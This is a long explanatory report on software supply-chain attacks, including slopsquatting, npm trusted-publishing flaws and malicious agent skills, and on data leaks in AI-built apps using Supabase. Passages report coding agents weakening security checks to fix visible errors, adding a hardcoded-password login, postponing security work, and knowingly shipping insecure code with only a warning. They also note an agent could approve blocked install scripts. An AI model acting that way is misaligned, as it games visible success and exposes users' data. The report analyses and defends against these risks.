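Registries can defend against slopsquatting most directly by blocking the package names that AI tools invent. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats small variations, such as a hyphen in place of an underscore, as the same name. These rules stop attackers from registering a listed name or a trivial respelling of it, but they don't cover invented names that aren't on the list.

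On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI's security team and Socket the names that all five models in his experiment had invented. PyPI said outsiders could still register 41 of them but didn't say which. By his later count, the list contained 121 PyPI names, so PyPI's rules already blocked about two thirds. He has since dropped 33 of the 121, mostly because they came from correct import statements. The number of really invented names that outsiders could still register could therefore be from about a dozen to 41, and Churilov has asked PyPI for the details.

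Socket, a private company, reviewed the 18 npm names because Churilov couldn't find a suitable way to report them to npm. It ruled out six: the four Ember names, a package that already existed, and a placeholder. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support portal sent people to a bug bounty programme that he considered unsuited to academic findings. A registry can't block names it doesn't know about, so providing an address for such reports would be an easy improvement.

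After removing malware, npm can leave an empty package under the same name. This placeholder stops another attacker from taking the name, and an agent that installs it gets nothing harmful. Placeholders require very little of npm, and they are useful because models keep suggesting such names after the malware is gone. The models in Churilov's experiment also suggested 15 npm names whose packages had been unpublished (withdrawn). Two of those names have malware records.

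Registries could also reserve invented package names before an attacker uses them, as Spira and colleagues recommend. Reserving the 104 names that all five models invented looks worthwhile, because models produce them often and finding them takes little effort.

Reserving every invented name in Churilov's data would be harder to justify. Some might suit real projects, and honest publishers would be unable to use them. The registry would also have to repeat the search as new models came out, and give publishers a way to appeal.

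### Should repository names be unique?

Spira and colleagues propose a stricter rule for code hosts. GitHub could drop the owner from a repository's name, or forbid two owners from using the same project name. Either change would prevent an attacker from creating a second project with the same name. That would stop the attack they tested, in which a model gets the project's name right but invents the owner.

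The rule would also disrupt ordinary work on GitHub. Someone who wants to fix a bug in another person's project usually forks it, and the fork normally keeps the original name. GitHub would have to rename very many of these copies. Many unrelated projects also share plain names such as "website" or "notes", and only one owner could keep each name.

If a rule requiring unique names exempted forks, an attacker could fork the real project and then edit the copy. Such a rule would also give control of each name to whoever registers it first. Most npm names are already unique across the registry, which is why an attacker can exploit a name invented by an AI tool by registering it first.

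A narrower rule would probably work better. GitHub could restrict new uses of a trending project's name for a few weeks, or warn an agent's download tool when a much more popular project has the same name as the one it is downloading. The warning wouldn't restrict forks, but agent makers would have to make their tools respond to it.

GitHub already retires a repository's name permanently, but only if people cloned the project more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted their account (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Less popular names become available again, which mattered for npm.

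### Trusted publishing and provenance

Traditionally, a maintainer proves their identity to a registry with a secret token, and a thief who copies the token can publish until someone revokes it. Trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025, removes the need for such a token. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

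An attack like the one on Cline's command-line tool becomes much harder when there is no permanent key to steal. Maintainers have to do the setup, and some kept an old token because the new system didn't fit how they released software. npm has removed some of these obstacles. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) describes a command that sets up many packages at once, and since September a package can have several configurations, such as one for stable releases and one for test releases.

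Trusted publishing also automatically produces a provenance attestation, which GitHub (2025) describes as cryptographic proof of a package's source and build environment. But the attestation doesn't prove that the code is safe, as the malicious releases of OpenAPI React Query Codegen showed.

The worm that hit TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, in May 2026 shows how an attacker can get into a release process that npm trusts. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for build records, traces the attack to a `pull_request_target` workflow that ran a stranger's code. That code tampered with a cache that the release workflow later loaded. Once inside the release workflow, the attacker's code took the identity token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm, bypassing the workflow's conditions for a release.

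In June, the Miasma worm got into more than 30 Red Hat packages. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, someone used a compromised maintainer account to add a fake release workflow to short-lived branches of the repository. The releases had valid provenance and npm accepted them, although the attacker never touched the protected main branch. A rule that accepted releases only from the main branch would probably have stopped this attack, but not the one on TanStack, which went through the real release workflow.

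### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm, which identified trusted repositories by owner and project name rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns to each one. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom, compares this to a house whose new occupant automatically gets the key when the owner moves out.

Suppose Mara has an npm package that she publishes by hand. She sets up trusted publishing from a GitHub repository, but renames her GitHub account before releasing anything that way. A stranger takes her old account name, creates a repository with the same name as hers, and adds a workflow file with the right filename. GitHub gives this workflow a genuine identity token. The token contains the permanent number of the stranger's repository, but npm checks only the name, so it lets the stranger publish a new version of Mara's package.

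Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and repositories. The malicious release would even have valid provenance. Its provenance record would list the stranger's repository, but under the address that Mara once told npm to trust, so someone comparing names would probably notice nothing wrong.

The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if the trusted repository had never published a version of the package, because npm started using the permanent number after the first successful release. A maintainer who had set up trusted publishing and used it was therefore safe from this attack.

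Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million downloads a month between them, or several hundred each on average. Few can have been very popular, though a single hijacked package could still have done serious damage if the right developer had installed it. The packages were open to takeover, but Myers told Zorz it is unknown whether attackers ever used the flaw. Adebayo reports that Bloom blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of them. This shows that agents do request such packages, but not that the package contained malware.

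GitHub, which owns npm, received Bloom's report on 6 June and confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and ignored six later messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that new trusted publishing configurations would expire unless maintainers used them to publish within 48 hours. The first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent ID number, and switching to another repository starts a new 48-hour period.

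An attacker would now have to claim an abandoned name within those two days. This is a small inconvenience for maintainers, who only have to delay the setup until they are ready to publish. npm also now rejects identity tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments, as it already did for those triggered by `pull_request_target`. This removes another way for an outsider to start a release.

### Approvals, account freezes and signatures

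Staged publishing protects better against an attacker who controls a release workflow. The workflow uploads a version, but npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone. In the TanStack attack, the attacker would also have needed this approval if the maintainers had required it for every release.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that few maintainers may benefit from staged publishing because it is optional. It takes extra time at every release. Maintainers could also start approving releases by habit, as people do with coding agents' permission requests, though releases are far less frequent.

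npm has also made it harder to use a stolen account. If the owner of a high-impact account changes its email address or uses a two-factor recovery code, npm makes the account read-only for 72 hours. The real owner then has three days to notice before a thief can publish. InfoQ reports that programmers on the discussion site Hacker News disagreed about the length, since a maintainer might be ill or travelling for longer than that.

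One of them described a case where a freeze might not help. He bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which would have let him reset the author's password and potentially send code to about 70,000 companies. An author who no longer uses an address is unlikely to notice a reset within three days. Since 2025, PyPI has addressed this problem more directly by checking for expired domains and no longer treating email addresses on them as verified.

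The same programmer wanted npm to support signatures made with the author's own key. A thief who got into the author's account wouldn't have that key, so users' computers could reject the thief's release. Another commenter replied that if a project keeps the key in its release system, an attacker who controls that system can sign malware with it. Both points are right, so the value of signing depends heavily on where authors keep their keys. Authors would also have to look after the keys for years. InfoQ reports that npm has declined to add the feature for a decade because it might discourage contributors.

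A signature also helps only if the user's software checks it. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) simulated a compromised registry that added malicious code to legitimate packages, and tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect the change. Only two verified every package they downloaded. Fewer than half checked for tampering by default using lockfiles, which record the exact components a project uses. Attackers don't often control the registry itself, but the break-in at Cursor was similar because someone altered an extension after its publisher had released it.

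### Screening uploads

According to *Securing the Open Source Supply Chain Across GitHub*, npm scans every package version for malware, and people review the detections before npm acts on them. The review protects honest publishers from false alarms, but users may install the package before it is finished.

Staged publishing can avoid this delay for users. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a maintainer can now approve a staged version only after the malware scan has finished. Scanning before release makes the publisher wait, but this is much less harmful than letting users find the malware first.

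Skills are harder to screen than packages because the harmful part may be ordinary prose. Trail of Bits, the security company where Ryan works, showed in June 2026 that attackers can evade skill scanners. TechRadar reports that the copied skills on skills.sh became malicious only after they were uploaded, so a single scan at upload would have missed them.

Marketplaces have started to screen more thoroughly. In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would check skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, block those flagged as malicious and rescan the rest every day. Daily scans help when a skill's own files change, but they are much less useful when a harmless-looking skill sends the agent to a web page, unless the scanner follows the link and receives the same page as the agent.

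In early 2026, the Eclipse Foundation also began checking extensions for problems such as imitation names and leaked credentials before Open VSX publishes them. These checks could not have stopped the altered Claude Code extension in October, because the attacker put it into Cursor's cache and never uploaded it to Open VSX.

A marketplace could prevent more of these attacks by treating each change as a new submission. It would scan the new version, show users what had changed and keep delivering the old version in the meantime. This would delay legitimate updates and cost the marketplace money. This approach would work only if agents verified that they had received the approved version, and Plugin4Shell showed that they sometimes didn't.

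### Waiting three days

Scanners and researchers often find a malicious release within hours, so users can avoid many attacks by waiting before installing new releases. GitHub has built this delay into Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. By default, Dependabot now waits three days after a new version comes out before proposing an ordinary update.

Suppose Mara's booking site uses a TanStack package. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on Monday 11 May, and that an outside researcher noticed within 20 minutes. Assume that npm removes them by midnight. Without a wait, Dependabot could propose the update that evening, and Mara's automation could install it to run the tests. With a three-day wait, Dependabot could propose the update on Thursday evening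 at the earliest, and by then npm would have removed the malicious version.

Now suppose the maintainers release an urgent fix at the same time on Monday, for a flaw that attackers already exploit. If the three-day wait applied, the site would stay vulnerable for up to 72 extra hours. Dependabot reduces this problem by handling security updates separately, so it can propose the fix without the wait if GitHub's database lists the flaw. But if the maintainers fix the flaw without announcing it, or the database lists it late, Dependabot treats the fix like any other update.

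| Released on Monday at 19:20 | Without a wait | With a three-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious version that npm removes by midnight | The site may install it on Monday | The site avoids it |
| Urgent fix for a listed flaw | The fix is available on Monday | No difference, since security updates skip the wait |
| Urgent fix for an unlisted flaw | The fix is available on Monday | The site stays vulnerable until Thursday |
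| Malicious version that nobody notices for a month | The site may install it on Monday | The site may install it on Thursday |

The exception for security updates seems hard to abuse, because an attacker who described a malicious release as an urgent fix would also need a false listing in the database.

The XZ Utils backdoor belongs in the last row because it was discovered about five weeks after the first backdoored release. The altered skills on skills.sh also belong there because they stayed on the site for weeks. A longer wait would catch more of these attacks but also delay more unlisted fixes, and no particular number of days is obviously right. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suggested measuring how long maintainers take to start dealing with a compromise, and setting the delay slightly longer than most of them take.

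If everybody waited to install new releases, malware that comes to light only when it damages something would be discovered later. Scanners and researchers could still find other malware, because they can examine a release without waiting for a victim, as the researcher did with TanStack.

Dependabot's delay covers only the updates it proposes. When Mara's agent runs an install command itself, it could still fetch a version released five minutes earlier. Some package managers, such as pnpm, let users set a minimum age for releases, and this setting also applies to commands that an agent runs. That makes it more useful than Dependabot's delay for people who let agents choose packages.

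### Limits on install scripts

Waiting reduces the chance that Mara installs a malicious package, and her package manager can also limit what such a package does during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that version 12 of npm's installer, planned for July, would no longer run dependencies' install scripts unless the project had approved them. Version 12 would also block dependencies from Git repositories or web addresses instead of the registry, unless the user allowed them.

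GitHub had offered the block on Git dependencies as an option since February because turning off scripts didn't fully protect users. A package from a Git repository could include a settings file that replaced the Git program and so ran the attacker's code during installation, even with scripts off.

These changes stop malware that runs during installation, but not malicious code that runs when a program loads the package, as it did in MemTensor's PyPI package. Developers face most of the inconvenience, because some legitimate packages need a script to build part of themselves, and those packages will fail to install until someone approves the script.

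Coding agents could weaken this protection. If an installation fails because npm blocked a script, an agent with shell access could run the approval command as it would any other fix. npm also stores approvals in a project file, so a template copied from a stranger could come with a malicious package's script already approved. Agent makers could limit both risks by requiring the user to approve install scripts outside the agent's session.

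### Withdrawing a bad component

Removing a component from a registry prevents new downloads from it but doesn't clean computers that already have a copy. npm can replace a malicious package with a placeholder. PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project, which blocks installation while staff investigate. Quarantine lets staff act before they are certain and reverse the decision if they were wrong, but a false alarm still hurts the publisher and breaks the builds of anyone who depends on the project.

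Some marketplaces can also remove add-ons from users' machines. Microsoft keeps a list of malicious VS Code extensions, and the editor automatically uninstalls any extension on it. An agent could do the same for plugins and skills by checking a list of withdrawn add-ons at the start of each session. It would have to recognise copies by their contents as well as their names, because people paste skills into their own projects, where the marketplace has no record of them.

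Even automatic removal may come too late. Uninstalling the altered Claude Code extension didn't necessarily stop the background scripts it had started, and a thief can keep using any keys a malicious component has already sent out. Marketplaces should therefore tell affected users exactly which versions were malicious, what else to delete and which credentials to replace, as Cursor did. A marketplace can't send that warning if it counts installs without recording who made them.

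## Why do apps built by AI expose their users' data, and how many do?

If a marketplace warns Mara that one of her skills was malicious, she can delete it and replace her keys, but the clinic's patients can't protect their records this way. Strangers could also read those records without using any malicious skill or package, because the booking site's database may send its contents to anyone who requests them.

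Security companies have found thousands of apps that expose their users' data, many of them built with AI. The usual cause is an access rule that is missing or carelessly written. It is unclear whether AI-built apps have this fault more often than similar apps written by people, because nobody has properly compared the two.

### The rule missing from the booking site

Suppose the clinic's receptionist makes the site with an app builder that stores the appointments in Supabase, a hosted database service. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Supabase as the service Lovable connects to most often.

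In an older design, the browser contacts a program on the app's server. That program checks who is asking, then queries the database with a password that visitors never see. Supabase lets an app work without that program. As Stanley explains in a newsletter, Supabase creates a web address for each table, and AI tools write code that queries the database directly from the visitor's browser.

The browser needs a key to access the database, and any visitor can find that key in the page's code. According to Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a security scanner, limited access with this public key is expected. The key identifies the app, not the person using it, so protection has to come from row-level security (RLS), the database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change.

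The booking page might fetch a patient's appointments with a line like this, modelled on the sample code in Supabase's *The Postgres Development Platform*:

```js
supabase.from('appointments').select('*').eq('patient_id', user.id)
```

The last part limits the results to the logged-in patient's rows. But this line runs in the visitor's browser, so a visitor can send the same request without the last part. If the table is open to the public key and has no access rule of its own, the database returns every appointment, including other patients' names and reasons for coming.

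These lines add the missing rule:

```sql
alter table appointments enable row level security;

create policy "Patients read their own appointments"
on appointments for select
to authenticated
using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

The first line makes the database withhold every row unless a policy allows access. The policy lets logged-in patients read the rows with their own ID. The database takes that ID from a signed login token, which a visitor can't forge, so removing the filter in the browser no longer exposes other patients' rows. The site would also need policies for making and cancelling bookings, and for the clinic's staff.

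A policy can be too permissive to protect the data. If the last line were `using (true)`, any logged-in patient could read all the appointments, and if sign-up were open, so could anyone with an email address. *Common security risks in vibe coded apps*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports that developers often write overly permissive policies.

### Why the site looks finished either way

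The receptionist tests the site by logging in as a made-up patient, and she sees one appointment. She would see the same with the correct policy, with `using (true)` or with no RLS at all, because the page requests only that patient's rows. She could notice the difference only by sending a request that the page never sends.

The opposite mistake is easy to notice. If the agent turns on RLS without adding a policy, the appointment list is empty and the receptionist complains. The quickest fix is a policy that allows everything. Testing an app by clicking through it therefore tends to remove rules that are too strict and leave those that are too loose.

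In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) traced 100 of the 1,186 flaws they found to agents fixing visible errors by weakening security checks. In one app, an agent got around a Supabase login error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed password written into the code.

How an agent creates a table also affects whether its data is exposed. Supabase's dashboard turns on RLS for new tables, but Stanley points out that someone who creates a table with SQL commands has to turn it on separately. Coding agents often use SQL commands. The Russian news site SecurityLab similarly warns in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (2026) that tables made by agents, migrations or outside tools can miss the dashboard's protections. Supabase has tightened the settings for new tables, but existing tables keep their old permissions.

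One such fault exposed the database of Moltbook, a vibe-coded social network for AI agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers could read a table of personal information about more than 17,000 users and found another 29,631 email addresses elsewhere in the database. The database also contained credentials that would have let an attacker post as any agent on the site.

### Four scans

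In March 2025, a researcher checked 1,645 apps that Lovable had showcased and found that 170 had databases open to strangers. The finding led to an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2025-48757, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) collects the posts that report these totals, alongside the official entry. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that customers are responsible for their own apps' data.

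Three security companies have since published larger scans. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reports that RedAccess looked for exposed apps made with four services in May 2026. UpGuard searched for open Supabase databases in September. SecurityLab describes UpGuard's method, and *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by the scanner vendor Abbi Labs, quotes UpGuard's count of databases with personal data. Cornelißen summarises an analysis of Lovable projects that Crissy Field published with the German newspaper Handelsblatt in November.

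| Scan | Where it started | What it checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable apps, March 2025 | 1,645 showcased apps | Whether the database answered without a login | 170 apps, with 303 open database addresses |
| RedAccess, May 2026 | About 380,000 public assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify | Whether anyone could open the app and see sensitive material | About 5,000 with sensitive corporate data, according to Axios |
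| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites that appeared to use Supabase | Whether the public key could read a table called "users", or another table that the database named in its reply | 16,326 readable databases, of which 9,104 held personal data |
| Crissy Field and Handelsblatt, November 2026 | 34,545 projects using Supabase, among 159,041 Lovable projects | Which database rows a site sent before any login, plus further read-only requests | 24,664 sites that sent rows, of which 7,403 included email addresses |

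The RedAccess result is the least certain. According to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, the magazine WIRED reported that more than 5,000 apps had almost no access control and close to 2,000 of those seemed to expose private data. That would be less than half the number of serious cases Axios reported. Axios confirmed several exposed apps itself, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. But WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* says the magazine couldn't confirm that the data it saw was real, or as sensitive as it looked.

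### Why the rates can't be ranked

Dividing each result by its starting figure gives 10.3% for the 2025 Lovable scan, 1.3% for RedAccess, 5.4% for UpGuard and 21.4% for Crissy Field. These percentages do not establish that Lovable's apps became twice as likely to expose data between 2025 and 2026, or that they are four times as likely to do so as Supabase sites in general.

The percentage of apps that expose users' data depends on which projects are included in the total. Crissy Field's 7,403 sites are 4.7% of all the Lovable projects it found, 21.4% of those using Supabase and 30% of those that sent any rows before login.

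The scans also counted different things. RedAccess counted apps that a stranger could open and see something sensitive in, which can happen when the owner leaves an app public, even if its database rules are correct. UpGuard counted databases with a readable table, whatever the table contained. Crissy Field's count of 7,403 included only cases with an email address in the rows.

The samples differ too. The 2025 scan covered apps that Lovable had chosen to showcase, while Crissy Field used the apps it found in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that Cornelißen notes doesn't represent all Lovable apps. UpGuard found its sites through a commercial database of website technology and Google's data on Chrome users, which probably favours sites with some traffic. According to WIRED, RedAccess counted only apps on the builders' own domains, so it missed apps that had moved to custom domains.

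Rates vary even more across other scans. Cornelißen mentions Christopher Helm's scan of 670 German websites, which found nearly half of the Supabase databases open. Symbiotic Security's *we scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* reports that 98% of its sites had at least one flaw, but almost every website does if minor flaws count. Only 39 of the sites (3.6%) had tables that anyone with the public key could read in full.

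Symbiotic also reports 172 sites where anyone could delete records, many more than it found where anyone could read them. That gap would be strange, and false positives may explain it. When RLS blocks a deletion, Supabase can still return a success response with no rows removed. A scanner that relied on that response would count a protected site as open, and researchers can't responsibly check by deleting somebody's data.

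### When a readable table isn't a leak

The clinic wants strangers to read some of its data, such as its opening hours and price list. A shop's product table, a blog's posts and a charity's contact addresses are also meant to be public, and the public key exists partly so that visitors can load them. Many of the 24,664 sites that sent rows to Crissy Field before login must have been working as their owners intended.

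An email address in an app's data doesn't prove that the app leaked private information either. Crissy Field warns that its 30% figure is not a confirmed leak rate, because some addresses were public contact details or test data. UpGuard mostly judged a database's contents by its column names, so some of the 9,104 may contain only invented customers. Base44 told Axios that the owners of two apps RedAccess had listed as exposed had made them public on purpose.

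The risk from a leaked Supabase key depends on which kind of key it is. Bytewise's *6 Supabase RLS Misconfigs in 90% of Vibe-Coded Apps* (2026) cites a scan in which 11% of more than 20,000 newly launched sites exposed Supabase credentials in their code. If those were public keys, the finding means very little. But Supabase also issues a secret key that bypasses RLS, and publishing that one would open the whole database.

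Many of the exposures whose contents researchers checked were serious. UpGuard examined a few databases closely. One, from a service for makers of adult content, held records on 65,467 users, including details from identity documents, and more than 100,000 private messages. Another held the personal and address details of 25,000 people who had dealt with an African country's consular service. A firm that helps people move to Canada had stored 884 passwords as plain text. Crissy Field found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, and over 200,000 chat messages from one forum. These cases show that real people's data was exposed, but not what share of the 16,326 or the 7,403 were as serious.

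The scans also miss leaks. UpGuard mainly looked for a table called "users", so a clinic's app whose only readable table was "appointments" could have been left out of the count. A scan that never logs in can't find a policy that lets any logged-in patient read other patients' bookings. The actual number of leaking apps could therefore be higher or lower than these totals.

All four scans measured exposure, not theft. Handelsblatt reported that, according to Cornelißen, thieves could have been exploiting the Lovable fault for at least a year, but this does not show that anyone did. A thief who reads an open table looks much like an ordinary visitor, so owners may never find out.

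### A closer look at 200 apps

Deng and colleagues looked for every kind of flaw, not only open databases, and they both read the apps' code and tested the apps from outside.

The researchers first had to decide which apps were built by AI. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, found 74,800 repositories, and removed those that were too small, too large or not apps. Of the 38,078 left, they kept an app only if AI had written its first saved change, at least 90% of all its saved changes and at least 90% of its lines of code. This left 9,041 apps, typically developed over about eight days. Of these, 984 were web apps live on the internet, and the researchers picked 200 of them at random.

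Four combinations of AI model and security instructions then audited each app, producing 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Merging duplicates reduced these to 2,125. Another agent tried to trigger each one harmlessly on the live site, which left 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers separately checked every remaining case and confirmed 1,186 flaws, counting only those that both judged exploitable.

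At least one flaw turned up in 182 of the 200 apps (91%). The researchers rated about two thirds of the flaws high or critical. Three kinds made up 60% of the total:

| Kind of flaw | Flaws | Apps affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control (people can reach data or functions they shouldn't) | 339 | 64% |
| Injection (the app treats a visitor's text as code or commands) | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failures (the app doesn't properly check who someone is) | 176 | 51.5% |

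The first row includes both missing RLS policies and server programs that fail to check permissions. Server code contained 77% of the access-control flaws. One of the affected apps, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information, much as the clinic's site might.

The researchers also examined how each flaw arose. More than half (658) came from what they call hidden security rules, requirements that a safe app must meet but that nobody put in the request. The receptionist, for example, asked for a booking site but didn't think to ask that patients be kept from reading one another's records. Another 50 came from security work that the agent postponed and never finished. One live app, whose code contained a reminder to add a password check later, logged in anyone who typed a registered email address.

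The confirmation process is much stricter than a typical vendor's scan, so the 91% deserves more weight than Symbiotic's 98%. But the 91% includes minor problems, such as inadequate security logs, which seldom help an attacker directly. All the apps were open source, and the owners of closed commercial apps may take more care. The study also covers only apps whose makers left the AI's name on nearly everything, and who may have looked at the code least.

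### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

The 200 apps came from whatever models their makers had used. To test newer models, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the confirmed flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which comes in weaker (Luna), middle (Terra) and stronger (Sol) versions. The basic test used Terra and a short request like one a non-expert would write. The researchers then changed one thing at a time and ran each task three times in each version of the test.

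| What changed | Runs in which the flaw came back (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 (25.7%) |
| Weaker model | 83 (39.5%) |
| Stronger model | 55 (26.2%) |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Request to review the changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| Request for code that is ready for production | 23 (11.0%) |
| Added skill with security guidance | 25 (11.9%) |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

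A better model helped only up to a point, since Sol did no better than Terra. Telling the agent that the code had to be ready for production more than halved the failures, and the receptionist could type that without knowing anything about databases. The detailed technical request led to many more failures. Deng and colleagues think it made the agent follow instructions more literally and rely less on its own judgement about security. The agent's records fit this explanation, though other detailed requests might work better.

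In 90 of the 434 runs where a flaw returned, the agent had explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A warning might be enough for Mara, but the receptionist would probably not understand it.

These percentages are not the chance that an app has a flaw. The researchers chose tasks on which an agent had already failed, so the rate for ordinary tasks is probably lower. However, an app involves many tasks. If ten of them each carried an independent 11% risk, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 69%:

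1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.69

This helps explain how a model can get most tasks right while most finished apps contain at least one flaw. The test also checked only for the original flaw, so a run that avoided it could have introduced a different one.

Comparisons with older tests are weak evidence of progress. Deng and colleagues cite early research by Pearce and colleagues, in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions contained flaws. Those suggestions were short pieces of code for tasks chosen because they were prone to particular mistakes, so the drop from 40% to 26% could be due to different tasks rather than better models.

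### Are AI-built apps worse than human-built ones?

None of the four scans compared AI-built apps with human-built ones, and neither did Deng and colleagues, whose replay test compared one AI setup with another.

Their paper includes reference figures from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues web security flaws. OWASP gives 3.74% as the share of applications with broken access control, against 64% in the study. Deng and colleagues warn against this comparison, which would make vibe-coded apps look 17 times worse, because the data sets differ greatly in scope and method. The researchers put each app through four AI audits, followed by live tests and human review, and nobody knows what the same process would find in 200 small apps written by people.

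UpGuard's scan covered both AI-built apps and others. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames apps designed by AI coding agents, but the reported totals don't separate these apps from the rest. AI agents now create 60% of new Supabase databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026). So even if most of the exposed databases were AI-built, that might only reflect how many databases AI builds. A fair test would have to compare AI-built apps with others of similar age, size and purpose.

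Two early experiments, one by Perry and colleagues and the other by Sandoval and colleagues, compared people coding with AI to people coding without it, but only on short pieces of code. Neither involved an agent that built and published a whole app.

People made this mistake without AI too. O'Reilly's *Avoiding Unwanted Data Manipulation and Undisclosed Exposures*, a chapter in a book about Supabase, describes an app that was leaking all its clients' personal data because of careless database code. The chapter attributes the leak to pasting together pieces from Google, Stack Overflow or ChatGPT without understanding them, of which only ChatGPT is AI. Tools for non-programmers have had similar problems. In July 2026, CERT Coordination Center's *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* warned that a flaw in Adalo, a no-code platform, let a logged-in user retrieve full user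 records from any of more than a million apps, and that the apps' makers could do nothing to prevent it.

There is still good reason to suspect that AI-built apps are less secure on average, because agents often leave out protections that nobody requests, and the people who use app builders are the least likely to request them. A professional such as Mara might also forget a policy, but she knows that policies exist. The difference would therefore come from who builds the app as much as from AI, and it should be much smaller between apps Mara builds with an agent and apps she builds without one.

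The number of people exposed could rise even if AI-built apps are no less secure than others. Without an app builder, the receptionist would probably have kept the paper diary or paid for an established booking service, whose programmers check who can read the appointments, rather than written a booking site by hand.

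## What should the hosts of AI-built apps do, and what have they done?

When the clinic's receptionist uses an app builder, the builder's agent writes the access rules, but the company that runs the builder may still hold her responsible for them. App hosts have improved their defaults and checks since 2025, but the improvements mostly protect new apps, and some hosts let people publish an app even after a scan finds a critical fault.

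### Who is responsible for an open database?

Lovable objects to CVE-2025-48757, the vulnerability catalogue entry about its customers' open databases, because each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application", according to the note that Intruder reproduces. Lovable still tells customers in its documentation that they are responsible for their app's security. When Handelsblatt confronted the company in 2026 about newly found leaks, it called the problem industry-wide, Cornelißen reports.

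Replit and Base44 made a similar argument about the apps that RedAccess found. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that public access to public apps is "expected behavior" and that owners can change the setting with one click. A spokesperson for Base44, which the website company Wix owns, compared the apps to public web pages. Replit, Base44 and Lovable also complained that RedAccess had not told them which apps it meant, which is a fair complaint because they needed that information to investigate.

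The hosts are right that only an app's owner knows which data should be public. A table of names could be a patient list or a play's cast list. Ordinary web hosts also host huge numbers of sites, and nobody expects them to check each one's access rules.

A dispute in February 2026 tested this argument. Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities in an education app hosted on Lovable. The app's login check blocked people who had logged in and admitted those who hadn't. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

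Khan says Lovable closed his first report without replying. According to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*, Lovable's security head, Igor Andriushchenko, answered that the company received a proper report only on 26 February and acted within minutes. He added that Lovable didn't host the database, and that users are responsible for acting on the results of Lovable's security scans. Khan thinks a platform should take responsibility for apps it generates and promotes. Lovable had featured this app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views.

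Khan has the better argument, because besides hosting apps, an app builder chooses the default settings, has its agent write the access rules, and sells the result to people who can't check it. Lovable has also encouraged those people to trust it. Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* quotes a 2025 thread in which the company promised to help keep apps secure "even if you don't know anything about security". In the same thread, Lovable suggested a human security review for sensitive data, but a customer who believed the promise would have had little reason to pay for one.

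A test of the app builder in Grok, the AI assistant from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), shows that an app's owner may be able to do little to protect it. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Claroc asked Grok to build a customer list app for a four-person sales team. Grok added sign-in buttons without being asked. But whenever someone signed in, the app's code added them to the team before checking whether they belonged to it, so the check always passed. Using an uninvited account, the researchers could view every customer, and they edited one record and deleted another.

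The owner of that app would have seen a login page and reasonably assumed it worked. She should decide who may see the customer list, but the host is much better able to make sure the app enforces her decision.

### Faults in the host's own systems

Customers can't be responsible for a fault in the host's own access controls, because they can neither see nor fix it. One such fault can also expose many customers at once, as happened at Lovable in spring 2026.

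A Lovable project has two visibility settings. One controls who can visit the finished site, and the other controls who can open the project in Lovable's editor and read its source code and the owner's conversation with the AI. Lovable explains in *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) that the second setting was once public by default for all projects on its free plan. Many users thought "public" referred only to the finished site.

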